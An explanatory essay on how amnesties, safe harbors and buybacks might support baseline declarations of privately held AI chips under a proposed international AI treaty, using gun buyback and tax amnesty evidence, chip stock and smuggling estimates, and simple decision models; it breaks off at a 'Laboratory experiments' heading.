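# Amnesty periods and safe harbors for late declaration of privately held AI chips

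## What a chip declaration asks of private owners, and where an amnesty fits

An AI chip is a processor built for the repetitive arithmetic behind modern artificial intelligence. Developers use thousands of these chips together for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. They also use them for inference, which is running the finished model for its users. Drafters of AI treaties measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one H100, a chip designed by the American company NVIDIA. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superhuman AI, estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

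Governments that agreed to limit AI development would need to know where AI chips are, and many of the chips belong to private companies, universities and dealers. Each government would therefore ask owners for a baseline declaration, the first full list of covered chips, which inspectors would compare with everything they find later. An amnesty period lets owners declare without punishment before penalties begin. A safe harbor is a standing rule that protects some owners who declare late. No government appears to have enacted either for AI chips, so the evidence on how they might work comes by analogy from gun amnesties and buybacks, tax authorities' voluntary-disclosure programs and the declarations that arms-control treaties require of industry.

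### Why a treaty would count chips

Unlike software, which can be copied in seconds, chips are physical and expensive, and about 90 percent of the most advanced ones come from a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think tracking chips is a more reliable way to police AI computing than searching for secret data centers. A covert data center may be hard to detect, and newer training methods let many scattered sites act as one. Chips are also closer to the activity that a treaty would regulate, and their supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. The method Scher and Thiergart describe first establishes where the chips are at one moment, through self-reports and physical inspection, then monitors them with cameras or tamper-resistant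 mechanisms on the chips.

An error in that first count lasts, because an inspector who finds all 400 listed chips learns nothing about another 50 in a warehouse that was left off the list.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that old chips should be covered even though factories will soon outproduce the existing stock, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world total.

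### The draft agreement's Article V

That paper contains a full draft treaty, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. No state has adopted it, and when the work appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still wrote that the political will for it did not exist. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and monitors runs above 10²².

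Article V applies to existing chips in any covered cluster, meaning a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. Two of the common eight-chip servers are exactly at the limit, so a third in the same building would exceed it. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place or connected by a fast network. The drafters chose the limit partly because, at a realistic but optimistic rate of use, 16 H100s need about a week to reach the point where monitoring starts and two years to reach the prohibited level.

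Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state must gather its covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them to the Coalition Technical Body, the inspectorate that the treaty would create. The register lists the chips' location, type and quantity, any serial numbers or other identifiers, and the equipment that links the chips. The state must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer. Broken chips count as working until the inspectorate certifies their destruction, and nobody may split a cluster to get below the threshold.

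These duties fall on states, which would pass them on to owners through domestic law. Under Appendix D, on finding the chips, everyone above the threshold must report to the national authorities. The owner's deadline would have to fall well before day 120, because officials need time to check the returns and compile the register. The appendix allows more time for small holders than the article it supports. Under its schedule, authorities would finish registering clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents only in the second year. A drafter would have to resolve that mismatch before setting a deadline for a small holder such as a university.

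Appendix D offers owners money, but no amnesty or immunity. Governments may buy chips, compensate owners who keep control of their chips but house them in a monitored facility, subsidize the electricity, and buy broken chips at a reduced price to ensure they are destroyed. The appendix also proposes sting operations, in which police pose as buyers or sellers. The closest thing to legal protection is in Article X, which shields whistleblowers from civil and criminal action when they report violations, including concealed chips. The protection extends to employees, suppliers and anyone else with material information, so a holder who reported his own hidden cluster could perhaps qualify, though the drafters probably did not have this case in mind.

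### Declaring, moving and surrendering

Declaring a chip means telling the state that it exists, where it is and who owns it. Moving it means placing it in a monitored site while keeping ownership. Surrendering it means giving up ownership, with or without payment. An owner may accept one of these and oppose another. The draft agreement treats owners differently according to size.

Data centers above 10,000 H100-equivalents may stay in place and in private hands if they can be fitted with monitoring equipment. Clusters below 1,000 must move to a manageable number of shared facilities, and their owners then use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this overly onerous, since cloud computing customers already work that way. A hospital that bought its own servers to keep patient records in the building may disagree. Appendix D treats surrender as a voluntary sale, but for the United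 States it also cites the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which lets the government seize private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

Declaration is the smallest burden of the three, but a sensible owner will weigh it together with the other two, because in the draft it triggers them. A declared cluster comes under continuous on-site verification, and if inspectors cannot tell whether its use is permitted, the owner must power the chips off. An amnesty cancels the penalty for not declaring earlier but leaves all of these later burdens in place, and they may worry a lawful small owner more than the penalty does.

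Governments could also separate registration from further oversight. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) envisages a "census" of existing chips from chip makers' records, with a comparatively low registration threshold, because a registry is cheap to run and makes it easier to extend oversight later if the chips prove more dangerous than expected. Registration alone would frighten fewer people, but some owners will guess that the registry is meant to make later oversight easier.

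### Who holds the chips, and why they might stay silent

Large cloud operators have the most chips to declare and the least chance of hiding them. Their biggest sites show up in satellite images and power demand, and chipmakers' sales records list the buyers. They are more likely to declare late or wrongly than to declare nothing. They may miscount machines that they move and replace every week, or leave out a site that serves a military or intelligence customer. To accommodate that secrecy, the draft allows less intrusive inspection at sensitive facilities, which probably matters more to these operators than any promise of leniency.

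Many small firms and universities will not know that the rule exists, or that three servers bought by three departments count as one cluster if they share a building. Others will know but put off declaring, because someone has to go through the racks recording serial numbers and the machines will then be taken away. Few of them risk prosecution before the deadline, but once it passes, even those who missed it by honest mistake have a reason to keep quiet, because coming forward could get them prosecuted.

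Resellers hold chips briefly and in changing amounts. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a trade with a few major distributors and, below them, many smaller resellers worldwide. Boxed chips count toward the draft's threshold just as chips in use do. A dealer may stay silent to protect a customer list, and also because a full inventory could prompt questions about missing chips. Under US export rules, sellers, including foreign firms that resell American chips, are liable if they know that a buyer intends to divert chips to a forbidden destination. Existing records would not account for a dealer's stock without the dealer's help. Avellar and Grunewald note that US export filings show cumulative shipments, and that the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs.

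The remaining holders have chips whose purchase, import or transfer broke an earlier law. Scher and colleagues think it likely that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for the missing machines during an inspection.

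For anyone in this position, a declaration amounts to a confession that lists the chips' serial numbers. Under Article X, the inspectorate passes everything it receives to both Washington and Beijing. A Chinese company that declared smuggled chips to its own government would therefore in effect be telling the Americans, who could try to use the serial numbers to trace the seller. An amnesty from Beijing alone would do little to protect that seller, and any immunity clause has to deal with this problem.

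The number of people exposed to this risk is probably growing because the law keeps changing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for certain American-owned buyers. A shipment to Singapore that needed no license in October may have needed one in December.

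### What an amnesty adds

The same rule gives data-center operators 90 days to obtain a license if they already serve companies based in China or other restricted countries above a set volume, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is a transition period rather than an amnesty, because it gives operators time to meet a new duty without forgiving any violation. The first 120 days of a chip treaty would also be a transition period for lawful owners, who broke no rule by holding chips before they had to declare them. Amnesty matters to people whose chips were unlawful before the treaty and to people who miss the first deadline.

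An amnesty window is a fixed period in which owners may declare their chips without being penalized for failing to declare earlier, or for specified earlier offenses. A safe harbor has no closing date but sets conditions, typically that the owner come forward before the authorities find the chips. In a buyback, the state pays a set price for items that owners surrender. A buyback can accompany an amnesty, since immunity helps owners who fear prison but not those who cannot afford to lose the machines without payment.

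The measure of success is the completeness rate, which is the number of declared chips divided by the number that should have been declared. A high rate can hide many owners who have not declared. Suppose that one cloud operator holds 90,000 H100s and 500 small holders have 20 each. If only the operator declares, the rate is 90 percent, although 500 of the 501 owners have declared nothing. Their 10,000 chips, gathered in one place, could reach the draft agreement's prohibited training level in little more than a day. The rate is also hard to calculate, because the state does not know how many chips should have been declared.

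The case for an amnesty is that the state first needs a complete list of chips. Each missing chip weakens every later inspection, while punishing one university for late paperwork gains very little. Without an amnesty, an owner who misses the deadline can hide the offense only by staying silent, so the threat of punishment discourages late declarations. Holders of smuggled chips are in that position from the start. An amnesty also helps the police, because once careless and frightened owners have come forward, those who remain hidden are more likely to be hiding on purpose, and investigators can concentrate on fewer people.

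One objection to an amnesty is that it is unfair to owners who obeyed the law. A company that refused smuggled chips, and either paid more for licensed ones or did without, would watch a competitor keep what it had gained by breaking the law. Another is that people who expect an amnesty can break the rules now and plan to use it later. Because treaties take years to negotiate, talk of forgiveness could encourage smuggling in the meantime. A second amnesty would lead owners to wait for a third, and they could ask for one at the review conferences that MIRI's draft schedules every three years. An amnesty for private owners also does not address the concealment that most worries the drafters, which is a government hiding chips from its treaty partners. Finding those chips takes intelligence work and inspections, and a generous offer to universities and dealers should not count as evidence that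 a state has nothing hidden.

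## Estimating how many chips there are to declare

Before an amnesty window opens, officials need to estimate how many chips there are to declare, so that they can compare the number declared with that total. A later estimate comes too late to guide the budget or the search for missing chips, and critics can accuse the government of choosing a total that suits the result. New Zealand's 2019 gun buyback went ahead without a usable estimate, so although the police ran it well, nobody knows what share of the banned guns they collected.

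### New Zealand's unknown total

After attacks on two Christchurch mosques killed 51 people on 15 March 2019, New Zealand's Parliament banned a broad class of semi-automatic guns within a month. From 20 June to 20 December, the police paid licensed owners who handed in newly banned guns. People without a license could also hand them in without being prosecuted, but they weren't paid. According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020), 61,332 guns had been destroyed by the police or modified by gunsmiths to make them legal by 13 February 2020.

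The police could not work out what share of the total that number represented because New Zealand licensed gun owners but did not register most guns. An earlier paper register had errors in 66 percent of its entries, and the authorities decided that it cost more than it was worth. From 1983 the law required registration only of pistols and certain restricted weapons. In 1992 Parliament added military-style semi-automatics to the weapons that needed a special endorsement on the owner's license, and the police recorded those guns. Other semi-automatic rifles were not recorded, though an owner could turn one into a military-style weapon by fitting a larger magazine.

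Five days after the attacks, the police made a first estimate by taking the total number of each type of gun and guessing what share the ban would cover.

| Type of gun | Guns in the country | Banned guns, low guess | Banned guns, high guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military-style weapons | 13,175 | all | all |
| Rifles | 758,811 | 37,941 (5%) | 151,762 (20%) |
| Shotguns | 379,405 | 3,794 (1%) | 7,588 (2%) |
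| Total | 1,151,391 | 54,910 (5%) | 172,525 (15%) |

Only the first row came from records of the guns themselves. The shares for rifles and shotguns came from the police's knowledge and conversations with retailers they trusted. Two weeks later the police rounded the total up to 1.2 million and applied 5 and 20 percent to all of it, which gave 60,000 to 240,000. They had earlier applied 20 percent only to rifles, and extending it to every gun explains most of the increase in the upper estimate.

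The police then asked the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research, a consultancy, how reliable these numbers were. It had medium confidence in the total number of guns and low confidence in the share that the ban covered. Import records were a poor check because the tariff categories did not match the legal definition of a banned gun. Owners could also change a gun's status with a few parts, so the consultants thought even a large investment in better data would leave confidence low.

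Dividing 61,332 by the highest estimate gives a completeness rate of 26 percent, and dividing it by the lowest gives 112 percent. A rate above 100 percent is impossible, so the lowest estimate was too low, but the rest of the range fits both a scheme that found nearly every gun and one that missed about three in four. *Auditor-General's gun buyback report* (Nightingale, 2020) records that the police minister called the audit a vote of confidence in the police. The opposition's police spokesman cited the same range of estimates, said it was clear which way the scheme had gone, and called it a waste of money. The Auditor-General said he could not determine whether the scheme had delivered value for money.

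The police did much better with the guns they had recorded. Of 15,037 recorded military-style weapons, owners had handed in 10,009 by 20 February 2020, and another 4,211 were going through some official process. That accounts for 95 percent and leaves 817 guns to follow up individually. Even the recorded total was uncertain, because the same records had given a figure of 13,175 in March 2019, and by that count the police would have accounted for 108 percent.

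The records probably do not account for the whole 95 percent. Owners of these weapons had already applied for a special endorsement, so they were probably more law-abiding than average. The police also telephoned them directly, which they could do because they had a list.

### The world's stock of AI chips

A chip treaty would start from a better position, because a handful of companies design nearly all AI chips and most of them report their revenue to investors. The most detailed public count, *AI Chip Sales* by the research institute Epoch AI, uses those reports and covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia, the largest, it divides revenue from computing products ($102.3 billion in the year to January 2025) among chip models using the company's comments to investors, then converts each part into a number of chips using an estimated price. Nvidia's own count provides a check.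 Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites it as 4 million chips from the H100's generation, called Hopper, and 3 million from its successor, Blackwell, by October 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and assumes that about 16 million of these were running. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million, but it has the same growth rate as Epoch, so it may use the same data. For most chip types, the high end of Epoch's range is about twice the low end. Epoch's count leaves out unsold stock and chips from smaller designers, and it does not subtract scrapped chips.

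No total for 2026 has been published, and the stock has grown a great deal since the last one. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the capacity sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year. If sales in 2026 grew at that pace, the stock would pass 50 million by the end of the year. Chipmakers would then deliver well over 10 million more during a 120-day declaration period like the one in MIRI's draft agreement. The estimate and the declarations therefore have to refer to the same date, or new deliveries could be mistaken for old chips that someone had hidden.

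The least certain figure in New Zealand's estimate was the share of guns that the ban covered, for which the police had only a range of 5 to 20 percent. The equivalent for chips, the share in covered clusters (those above the 16-H100 limit), is less uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Nearly all of that is presumably in large data centers, so the covered share is between about 70 and 100 percent.

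The uncertainty is concentrated among owners other than the big companies, and these are the owners an amnesty is mainly for. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the big companies first and puts a significant minority under "Other", so mistakes about the big companies end up there. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that until April "Other" also included Oracle's Nvidia chips, which inflated it by about 1 million H100-equivalents. That was only 5 percent of the world total, but it would fill 62,500 clusters of 16. Epoch also doesn't estimate how many owners the category contains, which a government would need to know because it has to send each university and small firm a notice and perhaps an inspector.

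Ownership is also an awkward basis for a declaration. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, and Epoch counts those under the cloud companies that own them. Some data centers belong jointly to a technology company, a developer and outside investors. If the law requires "the owner" to declare, each may assume that another has done so, or all of them may list the same chips. Making the operator of the building responsible would avoid this and suit a register organized by location.

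A treaty also needs an estimate for each country, and these are less reliable than the world total. Epoch estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) describes no breakdown of Huawei's chips by owner and assigns them all to Chinese customers as a group. Data on individual Chinese sites are even less reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's list of large computing clusters and warned that the list's Chinese entries include only verified systems and are lower bounds.

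### Smuggled chips

For China, much of the uncertainty comes from chips that arrived in breach of American export controls. In an early attempt to count them, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS, 2025). The advertised stock implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, but the think tank's researchers called these data patchy and likely unreliable. Using press reports as well, they estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips during 2024. Epoch gives the 90 percent range for this estimate as 20,000 to 800,000.

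Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025 and estimates 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch based this estimate on two methods. On the export side, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of black-market dealers by the volume each one handles, which gave a median of about 700,000.

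The two results agree fairly well, but each depends on a guess about what investigators missed. Epoch assumes that investigators have detected about 25 percent of diverted chips, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. It based the 25 percent figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the chip estimate relies partly on analogy.

Smuggling moves chips from one country's total to another's without adding to the world total, because Nvidia has already recorded the sale. The effect on China's total is large. Epoch estimates that China has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents that it made itself or imported legally. If Chinese owners declared all of those and no smuggled chips, the completeness rate would be 65 percent on Epoch's central estimate of smuggling, 81 percent on its low estimate and 43 percent on its high estimate. American officials could then accuse Beijing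 of hiding more than half the country's chips, Chinese officials could answer that the true figure was under a fifth, and both claims would be within Epoch's published range.

### Records to match against declarations

A national total shows how many chips are missing, but officials need records with names to find out who owns them. The natural way to go through these records is to follow a chip from the factory.

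**Manufacturers' shipments** are the most complete starting point, since a chipmaker knows how many chips it sold and to whom. But Nvidia often sells to companies that assemble servers, so its sales records may name the assembler instead of the owner. Google designs chips for its own use, and the relevant records for those are its supplier Broadcom's. Sales records also don't show whether an owner has since scrapped or resold a chip.

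**Server makers' and resellers' invoices** can show where the chips went next, though an invoice may name a front company. In the Super Micro case, the indictment describes a buyer that could not have stored or used all the servers it ordered, and most of them allegedly went on to China through brokers. An official would find no declaration from that buyer, which would at least be a reason to ask questions. Comparing purchases with a physical count works better. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports that Epoch cites, while Nvidia's own inspectors found servers equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of about 50,000 has not been explained publicly, and Epoch's model allows that none of those chips may have reached China.

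**Customs records** may work better for chips than they did for guns, if officials have records from both the exporting and importing countries. A September 2026 comparison, summarized on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling but does not prove it, because the customs category for servers also includes machines without AI chips. Customs data also show trade between countries but rarely who owns the goods. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records, as well as trade data, for named cases of diverted chips. It counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents and concluded that its total was almost certainly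 too low.

**Data-center leases** would give an address, a tenant and usually the power reserved. They would not normally list the machines inside, and an owner who keeps servers in his own building has no lease. Records of **loans secured on chips** should be more exact, because a lender would likely want an inventory of what it can seize if the borrower defaults. They miss everyone who paid cash, which probably includes most smugglers and most universities. They may also name a company set up only to hold the chips, so officials would have to find out who controls it.

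**Power use** is the only record that does not depend on a sale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) starts from OpenAI's statement that it had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and converts this into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the conversion assumes that OpenAI's chips have the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales in each year. Power use is much less helpful for estimating what small owners hold. At OpenAI's 2023 ratio of roughly 2 kilowatts per H100, a cluster of 16 draws about 32 kilowatts, as much as 25 American homes. That would stand out on a residential street but go unnoticed in the electricity bill of a university laboratory or factory. Power records also miss chips that are switched off or still in their boxes.

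Officials could identify only a small share of the chips from public information alone. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's tally of known installations, lists 460,904 Hopper chips in operation, about 12 percent of the 4 million that Nvidia shipped. The rest of the evidence is in company files, and the law that creates the declaration should also require companies to hand over those records, preferably before the declaration period opens.

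Combining them creates a security risk. In December 2019, a contractor changed the New Zealand buyback's computer system without permission, and an outside user gained access to 436 people's records, some of which included bank details and license numbers. A combined list of AI chips and their addresses would interest thieves and foreign intelligence services.

### Estimating the owners on no list

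Even good records leave out some owners. Statisticians can use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many are missing, with a method called capture-recapture that biologists developed for counting animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, releases them, and later catches a second batch. If 30 percent of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about 30 percent of all the fish in the lake.

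Suppose that a government wants to know how many small owners of covered clusters it has. Server makers' invoices give it 400 names. Power and lease records give 300, of which 120 are also on the invoice list. The invoices therefore caught 120 of the 300 owners on the second list, or 40 percent. If they caught 40 percent of everybody, then 400 is 40 percent of the total and there are 1,000 owners. In general the estimate is the size of the first list times the size of the second, divided by the overlap:

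400 × 300 ÷ 120 = 1,000

The two lists together contain only 580 different names, so 420 owners are on neither. If 500 owners then declare, a government that relied on its lists would report a completeness rate of 86 percent (500 of 580), but the better figure is 50 percent (500 of 1,000).

This method assumes that being on one list does not make an owner more or less likely to be on the other. For chip owners, that will often be false. Suppose there are 1,000 owners, of whom 300 are conspicuous, such as universities that buy openly and run their own machine rooms, and 700 are obscure. Each list includes 80 percent of the conspicuous owners and 10 percent of the obscure ones. Each list then has 310 names, and 199 names are on both. The formula gives 483 owners, less than half the true total, because almost all the owners on both lists were easy to find.

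Deliberate hiding has a worse effect. If another 500 owners bought through front companies and keep their machines in buildings leased in someone else's name, they will be on neither list. The lists will still have 400 and 300 names with 120 in common, so the formula will still give 1,000 owners when there are 1,500. If the other 1,000 all declare, the government will announce that every owner has declared, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake.

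Clerical errors have the opposite effect. If officials don't realize that a university on one list and its research foundation on the other are the same owner, they count too few matches and the estimate rises. Recognizing only 80 of the 120 matches would raise the estimate from 1,000 owners to 1,500.

Epoch's smuggling cases show that the estimate can depend heavily on the overlap. The cases on its diversion list total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Those on its resale list for which it has a quantity total about 53,000, and some 9,000 of these belong to five cases that are on both lists. With these figures, the formula gives about 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents. But 44,000 on the resale list come from a *Financial Times* investigation, and Epoch cannot tell how many of them are the same machines as in the Super Micro indictment. If they all were, the formula would give only 282,000.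 Epoch does not use the formula, which fits these lists poorly because the five shared cases come from sources that described both ends of the same deal, rather than from two separate searches.

A government can get around the problem by drawing one of its lists at random. Inspectors could visit a random sample of all buildings with commercial electricity connections above 30 kilowatts. Hiding from the sales records would not change an owner's chance of a visit, so the share of discovered clusters already on the register would directly estimate the register's completeness among owners. But if one such building in a thousand contains a covered cluster, 5,000 visits would find about five, too few for a useful estimate. Inspectors would have to sample more heavily from places where chips are likely, such as commercial data centers and university computing departments, and weight the results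 to correct for that. A careful smuggler would put clusters in unlikely buildings, where the estimate would be weakest.

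## How an owner decides whether to declare

An owner who isn't on any of the government's lists will come forward only if declaring looks better than staying hidden. Economists have studied the same choice among polluters and tax evaders, and a simple version of their reasoning applies to chip owners.

### Comparing the two choices

Suppose an owner has 100 undeclared chips. The comparison uses eight quantities, and the values here are invented for illustration.

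| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of the chips to the owner if they stay hidden | $2.5 million |
| H | Cost of hiding them, such as rent paid through a front company | $0.1 million |
| q | Chance that the authorities find them | 0.2 |
| F | Fine for failing to declare | $1 million |
| S | Sanction for an earlier offense, such as smuggling | zero, then $5 million |
| P | Payment for surrendered chips, or the value of using them under monitoring | $2.0 million |
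| A | Fee for joining the amnesty | zero |
| r | Chance of punishment for the earlier offense even after declaring | varies |

Hiding costs H whatever happens. If nobody finds the chips, which has a probability of 1 − q, the owner keeps V. If inspectors do find them, the state confiscates them, collects F and imposes S. A prison sentence counts as the sum the owner would pay to avoid it. On average, hiding is worth

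(1 − q)V − H − q(F + S)

An owner who declares receives P, pays A and still runs a risk r of suffering S. He declares when that is worth at least as much as hiding:

P − A − rS ≥ (1 − q)V − H − q(F + S)

Take a university that bought its chips legally, so S is zero. Declaring is worth $2.0 million. Hiding gives an 80 percent chance of keeping $2.5 million, which is worth $2.0 million on average. Subtracting $0.1 million for the cost of hiding and $0.2 million for the risk of the fine leaves $1.7 million, so the university declares.

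The owner would declare if it thought the chance of discovery was above about 11 percent. At 10 percent, the low end of Epoch AI's range for the detection of diverted chips, hiding would be worth $50,000 more than declaring.

Owners probably differ most in P. A cloud company that already runs its chips for remote customers loses little when inspectors monitor the chips, so its P is close to V. A hospital that needs its servers on site may have a P far below V.

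These sums are averages, so they understate how much an owner who dislikes risk will favor declaring. If the university hides its chips, it has an 80 percent chance of being $2.4 million better off and a 20 percent chance of being $1.1 million worse off. Many administrators would prefer a certain $2.0 million to that gamble even if the averages were equal.

### Punishment for earlier offenses

Now suppose the same 100 chips were smuggled and the sanction for smuggling is $5 million. If the owner thinks there is a 50 percent chance of prosecution after declaring, declaring is worth −$0.5 million ($2.0 million minus half of $5 million). Hiding is worth $0.7 million, because the 20 percent risk now applies to $6 million of penalties, so the owner hides. If the state promises full immunity and the owner believes it, r is zero, declaring is worth $2.0 million again, and the owner declares.

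Moving the terms around shows why r matters so much:

P − A + H + qF + (q − r)S ≥ (1 − q)V

The earlier offense now appears only once, multiplied by q − r. It pushes the owner toward declaring if declaring makes punishment less likely than silence does (r < q), and toward hiding if declaring makes it more likely (r > q). In the example, the owner will declare as long as r is no higher than 0.26, slightly above q, because the other terms favor declaring by $0.3 million. A larger sanction brings this limit closer to q. With S at $10 million, it falls to 0.23.

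The same arithmetic gives the lowest chance of discovery at which each owner would declare.

| Owner of 100 chips | Declares if the chance of discovery is at least |
|---|---|
| Bought them legally | 11% |
| Smuggled them, and expects full immunity | 5% |
| Smuggled them, and expects an even chance of punishment after declaring | 34% |

Under full immunity, the smuggler is easier to persuade to declare than the university, because he has more to lose if inspectors find him. If he only half believes the promise, he is about three times harder to persuade. The risk of punishment after declaring could remain high if, for example, a second government receives the declarations or the promise does not bind a prosecutor.

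### What a state can charge for forgiveness

Charging smugglers for their amnesty would answer part of the complaint from companies that refused smuggled chips. Kaplow and Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a state can get offenders to report themselves without making the offense more attractive. In their model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act, knowing that an authority may examine them and will fine those it finds guilty. Anyone who confesses pays a smaller fine for certain and is not examined. An offender will confess if the smaller fine is no larger than the full fine multiplied by the probability of examination. If the state sets the two equal, offenders pay the same on average as before, so deterrence does not change, and the authority no longer has to examine people who have confessed.

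For the smuggler above, the equivalent is an amnesty fee of $1 million, or 20 percent of $5 million. With full immunity, declaring is worth $1.0 million and hiding is worth $0.7 million, so the smuggler still declares but pays something for the offense.

The chance of discovery, q, is the owner's own guess. A smuggler who puts it at 5 percent would only just accept a free amnesty, because declaring is worth $2.0 million and hiding $1.975 million, but would reject an amnesty that cost $1 million. That fee raises the lowest q at which a smuggler declares from 5 percent to 16 percent. It therefore deters smugglers who think they are unlikely to be found, and some of them will be right.

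Kaplow and Shavell relaxed some of the assumptions behind their result. If people dislike risk, the case for self-reporting gets stronger, because confessing replaces an uncertain punishment with a known one. If inspectors sometimes miss the guilty, the sanction for confessing has to fall in proportion. For example, if inspectors visit a fifth of sites but miss hidden chips a quarter of the time, q is 0.15 and the fee should be $750,000.

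Processing each report also costs money. With a 20 percent chance of examination, self-reporting saves money only if an examination costs more than four times as much as handling a report. The parties to a chip treaty would probably accept a loss here, since the treaty's purpose is to produce a complete list of chips. Kaplow and Shavell note a similar benefit of self-reporting, which is that early word of a toxic spill can help limit the damage.

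They also distinguish between searching a population for unknown offenses and investigating an offense the police already know about. For a known offense, they would give a large penalty reduction to someone who confesses while the police have little evidence and a small one to someone the police have nearly caught. Under this approach, a chip buyer whose servers' serial numbers already appear in an indictment would get a smaller reduction than a buyer nobody suspects. An amnesty that offers everyone the same terms is simpler but loses that distinction.

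Inspectors have to keep checking owners who have declared, because an owner can declare some chips and hide the rest. Suppose the university declares 60 of its 100 chips, and the fine and the cost of hiding shrink in proportion to the number hidden. If the chance of discovery stays at 20 percent, the declared 60 are worth $1.2 million and the hidden 40 are worth $0.68 million. The total of $1.88 million is less than the $2.0 million from declaring everything. If inspectors trust declared owners and the chance falls to 5 percent, the hidden 40 are worth $0.89 million, and the total rises to $2.09 million, more than the university would get by declaring everything. In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, nobody who reports is examined afterwards. When they extend the model to offenses of different seriousness, they require the expected penalty for lying to be at least as large as the gain from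 admitting to a less serious offense.

### Owners who expect another chance

The calculation so far treats the decision as final, but an owner may expect a second amnesty. Suppose the university expects an identical window in a year and sees a 5 percent chance of discovery before then. The later declaration is worth $1.9 million. Subtracting $0.05 million for the risk of the fine and $0.1 million for a year of hiding the chips leaves $1.75 million, which is $250,000 less than declaring now. The university therefore waits if a year of unmonitored use is worth more than $250,000, a tenth of the chips' value.

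In *The Economics of Tax Amnesties*, Malik and Schwab (1991) explain why some people come forward later even though their finances have not changed. In their model, taxpayers do not know when they file how much evasion will trouble them. Some later wish they had been honest, and an amnesty lets them correct the return. But people initially report less income as an amnesty becomes more likely, so the government must weigh the revenue this loses against what the amnesty brings in.

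Andreoni (1991), in *The desirability of a permanent tax amnesty*, assumes the worst case, an amnesty that never closes and that everyone expects. He notes that without surprises nobody would plan to use it, because a person who knew he would confess could have been honest from the start. But in his model, a taxpayer underreports and then suffers an unexpected financial loss before any audit. The loss makes the remaining risk harder to bear, so he pays the tax to be rid of it, and the amnesty works like insurance against bad luck.

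People cheat more on their taxes when an amnesty insures them, but only to the extent that they expect to use it. When they do use it, the treasury recovers unpaid tax from the old cheating as well as the new. Revenue can therefore rise if cheating was already common. In Andreoni's worked example, it rises only if more than half of taxpayers were cheating before the amnesty.

A standing safe harbor for chips would attract owners in financial trouble, such as a startup whose investors have left and whose hidden servers make the company hard to sell. The rest of Andreoni's argument about tax evaders doesn't apply well to chips. A tax evader who pays late makes up for most of the loss, but a late declaration cannot undo a training run. At the rate MIRI assumed when drafting its treaty, 100 H100s could reach the prohibited level of training compute in only about four months.

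Two other models suggest that an amnesty's effect depends on the enforcement around it. *Tax Amnesties and Tax Revenues* (Alm and Beck, 1990) found that amnesties can lower compliance if people expect another one followed by lax enforcement, and that the overall effect on tax collections is uncertain. *Tax Amnesties In A Dynamic Model of Tax Evasion* (Macho-Stadler, Olivella and Pérez-Castrillo, 1999), which models tax debts that last for two periods, found that compliance takes time to rise after inspections improve, and that an amnesty forgiving more than the penalties can raise compliance temporarily. A chip inspectorate may likewise have to operate for a while before owners take it seriously.

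### Laboratory experiments

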